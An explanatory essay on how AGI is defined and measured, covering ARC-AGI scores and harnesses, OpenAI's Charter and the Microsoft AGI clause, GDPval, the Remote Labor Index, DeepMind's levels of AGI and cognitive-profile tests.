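A task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the left grid into the right one, for instance by filling every closed shape with a colour. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chollet designed 1,000 of these tasks by hand and avoided language and other acquired knowledge. Version 2 kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), one aim of version 2 was to make it harder for programs to succeed by trying huge numbers of possible rules. People take about 30 seconds on a version 1 task and 300 seconds on a version 2 task.

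Version 3 replaced the puzzles with games. The foundation's launch report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player acts by pressing one of a handful of keys or sometimes by clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the easy first level serves as a tutorial.

| Version | Launch | Early scores | Later scores |
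|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020 contest), 53.5% (2024 contest) | 97.5% (July 2026), 98.5% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 90.4% (July 2026), 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (at launch) | 30.2% (July 2026), 99.9% (September 2026), 100% (November 2026) |

The contest entries ran under strict limits on computing power, while the later scores come from large commercial models, so part of each jump reflects bigger computing budgets. The July figures are from *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize's report on the Anthropic model of that name. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the previous record on version 3 as 7.8 percent.

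Some of the progress on the first two versions may be the result of practice. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning included the correct colours for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt did not mention ARC or its colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included plenty of ARC data. Its explanation is that models had trained on very many similar tasks, deliberately or not. In Chollet's formula, such practice is in the denominator, so it lowers the score. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the related question of whether a model that solves a version 1 task has acquired a rule that it can reuse on closely related problems. For version 3, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

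### Which humans?

To set a human standard for version 3, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting for special skill. Ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, and for many games six or more did. Its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games rests on this standard, so it could be true even if most people failed some of them.

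The standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. People who got stuck are excluded, so the reference human is a typical successful player, who is better than a typical member of the public.

That is still a more careful baseline than many tests have. *VISTA* (2026) describes one collection of games whose human scores come from two computer science graduate students. Another collection used 106 people recruited online, who had two minutes per game, and a test of visual ability used 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. A model that matched the "human" score on one of these benchmarks would not necessarily match it on the others.

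A machine's score on a level of version 3 is (h ÷ a)², where h is the human standard and a is the number of actions the machine took. If people need 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 50 scores 4 percent. The foundation ends the attempt at 50 actions in this example. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over games. A system that scores 30 percent could therefore have finished every level with nearly twice as many actions as people, or failed most levels and matched people on the rest.

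### Astra and its harness

By September 2026 the foundation had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 games it uses for commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The foundation also tested Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

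| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

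According to the launch report, a system beats the test when it matches human action efficiency, averaged over the private games. Astra essentially did this with the Provider Adapter but fell far short with the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly affected the score. This suggests that Astra's main problem under the Standard harness was keeping track of what it had worked out, since it was clearly able to solve the games.

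In March the foundation had refused to count any harness on its official leaderboard because, it argued, a future AGI would not need task-specific help. Good evidence for this policy came from a harness that researchers at Duke University built after seeing a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. Much of the intelligence in the successful run came from the people who wrote the harness. The Provider Adapter is less open to that objection because it uses general features that OpenAI built for long conversations. The launch report had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in companies' products.

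The Provider Adapter also seems closer to what the human testers experienced, since a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a move ago and doesn't have to reconstruct it from notes. But ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and a shared interface is the fairer way to compare different companies' models. The 99.9 percent score is the better measure of what Astra can do. A bet on "human level on ARC-AGI-3" that didn't name a harness would have been open to dispute.

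Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent on 17 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. It gives one version 3 score per model, without specifying the harness. Success on the old puzzles doesn't guarantee success on the games. In the same list, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on version 1, 81.7 on version 2 and 2.55 on version 3.

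Some researchers disagree about which ability the games measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on version 3 depends on perception, not planning. The launch report had concluded that perception did not limit the leading models, because Claude Opus 4.6 received the games in the same format both when it failed and when it scored 97.1 percent. If perception does hold back smaller systems, their low scores are weaker evidence of how well they learn.

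### As efficient as a human in what?

With the Provider Adapter at the max setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation thought that machines might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people. It found instead that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

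The comparison favours the machine in two ways. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason at length before every move without lowering its score. The human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each game they solved, but nothing extra for using fewer actions. People with more time and a reason to use fewer actions might have set a higher standard.

An action count also starts at the first move, so it leaves out everything Astra learned in training. Chollet's formula would count the relevant part of that learning as priors. People have priors too, including what they learned from years of handling objects and perhaps of playing video games, but nobody can calculate exactly how much prior knowledge Astra or a person has.

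People cost far less than Astra. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Testers received $115 for a 90-minute session and attempted about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. Some human attempts failed, but even if only half had succeeded, each solved game would have cost about $31 including the bonus, less than a tenth of Astra's price. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and calls the relationship "a key measure of efficiency". By that measure Astra had not reached human level, though a price cut could change that result without any change to the model.

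Energy use is harder to compare. ARC Prize points out that most of a tester's fee pays for their time and willingness to take part, not for the energy their brain uses. At 20 watts, a brain uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a session. That much electricity would cost 0.6 cents, or about 0.067 cents per game. ARC Prize gives no comparable figure for Astra. If electricity made up 1 percent of Astra's price, each game would have taken about 17 kilowatt-hours, roughly 5,000 times what the brain used. The 1 percent is an assumption, but the true share would have to be thousands of times smaller for Astra to match a person's energy use.

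AI could therefore become "as efficient as a human" on at least three different dates, because efficiency can be measured in actions, dollars or energy. Astra had reached human efficiency in actions on these games by September 2026. The date for dollars depends on what AI companies charge, and the date for energy depends on hardware, which may improve much more slowly.

### A test built to be replaced

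ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI, although others did. It had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

The foundation gave this warning in advance, so it did not change its criteria after the fact. But its position means that the series can only ever show that a system is not AGI. The launch report describes the aim as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and calls this gap a moving target. When systems close one gap, the designers look for another.

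*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the designers choose tasks on which current systems do badly. This helps researchers see where the leading models are weak, but it makes the scores a bad guide to how far away AGI is. A score near zero at launch reveals a weakness but is little help in predicting how long it will last. The best contest entry took five years to score above 50 percent on version 1, while scores on version 3 rose from 0.5 percent to 99.9 percent in about six months.

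A forecaster can still use the ARC-AGI series by naming a version, a set of games, a harness and a score. For example, "When will a model score 95 percent on the semi-private games of version 3 with the Provider Adapter?" was a well-posed question, and a model had reached that score by September 2026. "When will AI acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently?" is well posed only if someone specifies the resource used to measure efficiency and the human used for comparison. AGI could also be said to have arrived when nobody can devise another test that ordinary people find easy and machines find hard, but the date would then depend partly on how inventive the test designers are.

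The next version may also change the reference human. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. Few of the people tested at the San Francisco centre could have improved an AI system in 90 minutes. A test of that ability would probably have to compare machines with researchers, even if the foundation's definition still used the words "a human".

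## OpenAI's economic definition and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system can do, not by how efficiently it learns. Its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which includes nothing a forecaster could count.

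The Charter also commits OpenAI to forecasting AGI, because it promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Whether a rival has that chance depends on how one reads the definition of AGI, and nearly every word of that definition is open to interpretation.

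### Most of which work?

"Most" presumably means more than half, which could be measured by the number of tasks or by what people pay for them. A count of tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work, since preparing a tax return could be one task or forty. It also gives a one-minute errand the same weight as the design of a bridge. The two methods can also give different answers. Suppose an economy has ten tasks, nine worth 5 units each and one worth 55. A machine that outperforms people at only the nine 5-unit tasks does 90 percent of the tasks but 45 percent of the work by value, so it is AGI only if we count tasks.

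"Humans" could mean typical workers in each occupation or the best ones. Tax software may do better than a person who fills in his own return but worse than an accountant. "Outperform" is unclear too. If it means producing better results, a machine that does equally good work at a hundredth of the price doesn't outperform humans, even though employers would have every reason to buy it.

The Charter does not exclude physical work, and including it makes the definition much harder for a system without a body to meet. Suppose physical work accounts for 40 of an economy's 100 units of value. If only desk work counts, a system has to outperform people at tasks worth just over 30 units. If all work counts, the threshold rises to just over 50 units, and a system without a body could reach it only through the 60 units of desk work. It would have to outperform people at about 83 percent of desk work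 instead of about half.

The definition doesn't require anyone to use the system, so an AGI could sit unused in a laboratory. But adoption changes prices, so it still matters to a definition based on economic value.

### Which year's prices?

Suppose machines take over 60 percent of an economy's work by value, or 60 units out of 100. Competition between suppliers then cuts the price of those tasks to a tenth, while people go on buying the same quantities. The automated tasks are now worth 6 units and everything else is still worth 40, so the automated share is 6/46, or about 13 percent. The machines can still do everything they could before, but at current prices they no longer do most of the work.

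If tasks are valued at current prices, the threshold also rises as machines get cheaper. Let *x* be the original value of the tasks that machines do, out of a total of 100. After a tenfold price cut, those tasks are worth *x*/10 and the rest are still worth 100 − *x*. The machines' share is above half only if *x*/10 > 100 − *x*, so *x* must exceed 90.9. After a hundredfold cut, it must exceed 99.

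People usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. If they bought ten times as much of the automated work, its value would stay at 60 units and its share at 60 percent. A share at current prices therefore depends partly on how much more of the work people want, which is independent of what the machines can do.

If "economically valuable work" means whatever employers still pay people to do, each task that machines take over drops off the list, and machines might never be able to do half of what remains. For example, companies once employed people to do arithmetic. Electronic calculators took over that work, the workers moved to other jobs, and hardly anyone is now paid to do sums all day.

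A definition by value therefore has to fix a price year, for instance by referring to the work that people did in 2018 at 2018 wages, much as statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. But a list of 2018 work becomes outdated, because it leaves out every occupation that emerges later.

### The AGI clause

For several years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a good deal of money depended on what the term meant. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected the public statements about this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

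In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Because the licence would not cover AGI, the two companies needed a way to tell when AGI had been reached.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This criterion is far more precise than the Charter's definition, but it measures earning power rather than capability. If three companies sold equally capable systems, competition might keep each company's profits well below the threshold, while a monopolist could pass it with a weaker system. Because the criterion was the ability to generate the profits,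 somebody would also have to estimate that ability before the money came in.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the companies had changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement named no members and gave no criteria, so outsiders still could not tell what would persuade the panel. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

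Two months later they no longer needed either. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the Charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

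### Who would have gained from a declaration

The table compares the terms of October 2025 with those of April 2026.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, exclusive until AGI | through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API (access for developers) only on Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | any cloud provider |
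| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI had a strong interest in declaring AGI early. If the panel agreed, OpenAI could sell through other clouds and the revenue share would end. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to the models and products, including those built after AGI. It therefore had less to lose than under the original clause, which would have ended its commercial rights.

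Microsoft also owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. For each dollar OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have got back at most about 27 cents through its shares. A declaration of AGI would have helped Microsoft in one way: it would have lifted the limits on computing power for models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI.

In April 2026 OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring AGI, in return for a cap on their total and the freedom to use any cloud provider. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and received payments that no AGI declaration could stop. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

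The exchange is good evidence that AGI was an awkward trigger for a contract. The companies can use a calendar and a running total to tell when the payments end, whereas a panel's verdict on AGI would have been worth billions to one side and might have ended in court. The exchange is weaker evidence that the idea of AGI is hopeless, because both companies had other reasons to renegotiate. Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (2026) quotes an analyst, Dan Ives, who thought the deal would help OpenAI go public and help Microsoft depend less on OpenAI. The new terms are no evidence of how near AGI was. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the "AGI era" in September 2026, the payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether he was right.

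### Musk v. OpenAI

No court has ruled on what counts as AGI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, objected to its change from a nonprofit laboratory into a business. In his first lawsuit, filed in February 2024, he asked a California state court to find that OpenAI's model GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit that June and later sued in federal court.

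On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in Musk's federal case unanimously found that he had filed after the three-year deadline, CBS News reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jurors had not weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge expected an appeal to be difficult because when the deadline ran out was a question of fact. Even a trial on the merits might not have produced a definition of AGI, since the claims concerned what OpenAI had done with a charitable donation.

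### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI has tried to measure how well models do paid work. Its test, GDPval, is named after gross domestic product (GDP), and *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains how the company chose the tasks. OpenAI started with the nine industries that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. In each industry, it looked for the five knowledge-work occupations with the highest total pay, counting an occupation as knowledge work if at least 60 percent of its tasks involve no physical labor. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers, nurses and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on real work products such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

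The model receives a prompt with reference files and gets one attempt. Experts from the same occupation then compare its work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's work as better, equally good, or worse. The headline score is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties.

In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on just under half of the 220 tasks OpenAI has made public. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9 percent that December, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

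OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces a later model, includes no GDPval score in its launch tables. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks and covers models up to November 2026, ranking Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points. But it compares models only with one another and fixes the scale by setting one DeepSeek model's score at 1,600, so no score on it corresponds to human level.

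GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 percent on GDPval doesn't show that it met the Charter's definition, which requires machines to *outperform* people at "most economically valuable work". The score counts ties as well as wins. The tasks also require little autonomy, because someone has already defined them and collected the files. GDPval includes tasks like writing a nurse's care plan, but not physical work like turning the patient over. OpenAI acknowledges that a list of written tasks leaves out part of most jobs.

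OpenAI also found that models did the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts, not counting the cost of having people check and correct the results. If prices fell by anything close to that much, whether AI met a definition based on economic value could depend on which year's prices were used.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could complete entire freelance projects. They bought most of their 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include work in architecture, product design, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost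 more than $10,000.

Three evaluators compare the machine's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The index leaves out physical labor, teamwork, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A machine that scored 100 percent could therefore be worse than people at much remote work.

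In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent in mid-2026. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent, a difference of one project out of 240.

Some of the rise probably comes from a better harness. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In the mid-2026 tests, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

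The first results also include a real case in which two models rank differently by number of projects than by value. Grok 4 completed 2.1 percent of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent, but GPT-5's projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's $858. Manus, which led on both measures, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these made up only 1.2 percent of the total value.

Mazeika and colleagues avoid most of the price-year problem by valuing each project at what the professional charged for it, regardless of the later price of machine work. The prices come from several different years, and they don't adjust them for inflation. They also report "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of the whole fixed set of projects falls when each is done by the cheapest acceptable method, human or machine. In the example with 100 units, the cost falls from 100 to 46, so autoflation would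 be 54 percent, while machines could still produce 60 percent of the original value.

### Why one model gets two such different scores

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human's work on 84.9 percent of GDPval's tasks and completed 6.3 percent of the Remote Labor Index's projects. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 70.9 and 2.5 percent. Both tests count a tie with the human as a success, so ties can't explain the gap between the two tests' scores.

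The index's projects take longer, which may explain part of the difference between the two tests. But the Center for AI Safety found that models' success within the index did not fall as the human completion time rose. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

The index also does not seem to compare AI with stronger human workers than GDPval does. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork, a little over a year of full-time work, although they may have had experience elsewhere. GDPval's professionals averaged 14 years of experience.

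Differences in the kind of work probably explain much of the gap. GDPval's tasks often end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, and the agent has to watch, listen to or operate the result to find its mistakes. In 2025 agents delivered corrupt files, an 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Their few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for charts.

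The judging also differs, because GDPval's experts don't know which work is the machine's, while the index's evaluators know which is the professional's. That could bias them against the machine, but they also inspect the files as a client would. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did.

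The index comes closer than GDPval to the Charter's "highly autonomous", because an agent has to produce everything the client ordered, but GDPval covers more of the economy. The index includes only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and some of its projects, such as redesigning engagement rings and animating advertisements for tree surgeons, are work that few people do for a living. So 21 percent is no better than 85 percent as an estimate of the share of all paid work that machines can do.

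A forecaster who adopts the Charter's definition still gets very different dates from the two tests. If "most" means winning or tying on more than half of GDPval's tasks, AI reached that threshold between September and December 2025. If it means completing more than half of the index's projects, the best listed system had completed less than a quarter of them by late 2026. Surveys that ask AI researchers about labor also distinguish tasks from whole occupations, and an occupation requires more of a machine than even the longest freelance project.

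## Graded definitions: DeepMind's levels and the AGI score

OpenAI's Charter classifies systems only as AGI or not AGI, so it doesn't distinguish a system that falls just short from one that falls far short. Two groups of researchers have proposed scales instead. Google DeepMind's scale sorts systems into levels by comparing them with percentiles of skilled adults. A scale from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scores systems from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 means AGI.

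### Nine earlier definitions

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine existing definitions before proposing DeepMind's levels. Two of the nine depend on what happens inside the machine. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" is a program that literally has a mind, and Gubrud's 1997 definition requires the complexity and speed of a brain. Morris and colleagues rejected Searle's because there is no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness, and Gubrud's because modern language models do well without learning the way people do.

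Four other definitions concern what a machine can do. The Turing test is too weak, since language models have already passed some versions of it. Legg and Goertzel refer to the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, but don't specify which tasks or which people. Murray Shanahan's definition requires a machine that can *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a human. Gary Marcus's requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a person's, and he proposed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Passing all five may be necessary for AGI but wouldn't be sufficient.

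Two definitions involve money. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and Morris and colleagues object that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value. Mustafa Suleyman's "artificial capable intelligence" would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, but a machine that aims only at profit might pursue it in harmful ways. The ninth definition comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could do so many different things. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth isn't enough if the model is often wrong.

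"Levels of AGI" draws six principles from this review. A definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how the system works. It should require both breadth and skill. It should cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should count what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses the system. Its tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life. And it should describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single end point.

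### The grid

The levels form a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people hired online for small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
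| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall.

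The grid also shows how far apart the older definitions are. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI is at level 1. The definitions of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman fit best at level 2. OpenAI's fits best at level 4, though it would be closer to level 2 if "humans" means typical workers. Two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" could therefore mean systems three levels apart.

DeepMind's scheme rates autonomy on a separate scale of six levels, from a human doing everything to an AI acting on its own. OpenAI's definition requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", but under DeepMind's scheme a system that acts only when asked can still reach any level of AGI. Aguilera Briones credits the scheme with making the role of autonomy explicit.

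The names of the levels have caused some confusion. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which disputes that AI test results reflect one general ability, says that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at Competent *narrow* AI and not at any level of genuine AGI. Morris and colleagues did rate language models Competent for a few tasks, but rated them Emerging AGI overall. The levels were meant to replace the yes-or-no question of whether such a system is an AGI. The consultancy Forrester put GPT-6 Astra at stage one of its own four-stage scale, in a post called *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester's "Competent" does not refer to the median skilled adult, which is the standard in DeepMind's levels.

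### Skilled adults and ordinary ones

For every level above Emerging, the percentile refers to adults who have the skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. This makes a big difference for rare skills. If 2 percent of adults can translate Korean, the median translator is better at it than 99 percent of all adults, so a system rated Competent at it is in the top 1 percent of the population. If the list of tasks includes many specialist skills, no human could reach the Competent level on most of them.

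DeepMind's levels compare AI with skilled adults, but it is easy to overlook the word "skilled". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates AGI with the Competent level, which it describes as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and says such a system is roughly as intelligent as a single human. But the median human can't translate Korean at all, so a system could match that person by using a phrasebook. Morris and colleagues make a similar mistake when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Expert should mean at least the 90th percentile of people who can draw.

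### How many tasks make a system general?

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues declined to give a number, but they expected the required share to be very high, though probably not 100 percent. That is much more than the "over half" that "most" usually suggests.

Suppose there are 100 tasks. System A is Superhuman at 49 of them and Emerging at 51. System B is Competent at 51 and Emerging at 49. If "most" means more than half, B is a Competent AGI and A is an Emerging one, even though A is far more useful and dangerous. If "most" means 90 percent, both are Emerging. In general, if a system must reach a level on a share *q* of the tasks, its rating depends only on the result at that share of the way down its results, ranked from best to worst. With *q* at 90 percent, that is the 90th of the 100 results, so doing better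 on its best 89 tasks can't raise its rating.

A single overall level describes a system poorly when its capabilities are uneven, so Morris and colleagues suggested that companies publish the mixture of levels for each model. They also warned that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system able to learn new skills may reach the next level especially fast. The levels rank systems but don't measure the distance between them, so a system that took two years to reach one level might take ten years or six months to reach the next.

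Another objection is that the grid has only two columns, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose the five levels of generality mentioned earlier. This is a fair criticism of the grid, but less so of the idea behind it, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the *range* of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and a range can be wide or narrow. More columns would help to describe systems like A and B, but they would also create more borderlines, and somebody would still have to list the tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

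Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" to which people could keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. They didn't propose a test themselves. Adding tasks would keep the benchmark from going out of date, but a forecast made one year could be judged against a different test the next. Aguilera Briones notes that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

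### From levels to tests

Google DeepMind returned to the problem of testing in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

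They propose testing each faculty with a range of private tasks and having outsiders check the tasks and the results. People would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile shows, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system outperforms.

The human comparison group has changed since 2023 and is now a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school degree. A system could beat the median member of this group at every faculty and still fall well short of Competent AGI, which requires matching the median *skilled* adult.

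Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the system beats a different half each time. Being above the median on all ten is a much higher standard than being as good as the median person, and few people meet it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would (½¹⁰). People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, but even if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten.

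Burnell and colleagues published three profiles, all of hypothetical systems, and found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) measures real models, on eight dimensions of its own. The models have similarly shaped profiles. Language, social cognition and general knowledge are among their strongest areas. They are weakest in planning actions, using means to reach ends, and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight.

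### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which includes numerical scores. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or surpasses a well-educated adult in both breadth and level of ability. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities are organised.

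The theory, named after three psychologists, rests on a statistical method called factor analysis. Researchers give many people many tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, the two tests probably draw on a common ability, in this case short-term memory. The theory draws on more than a century of such studies and arranges abilities in three layers. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a map, are at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing are in the middle, and general intelligence is at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

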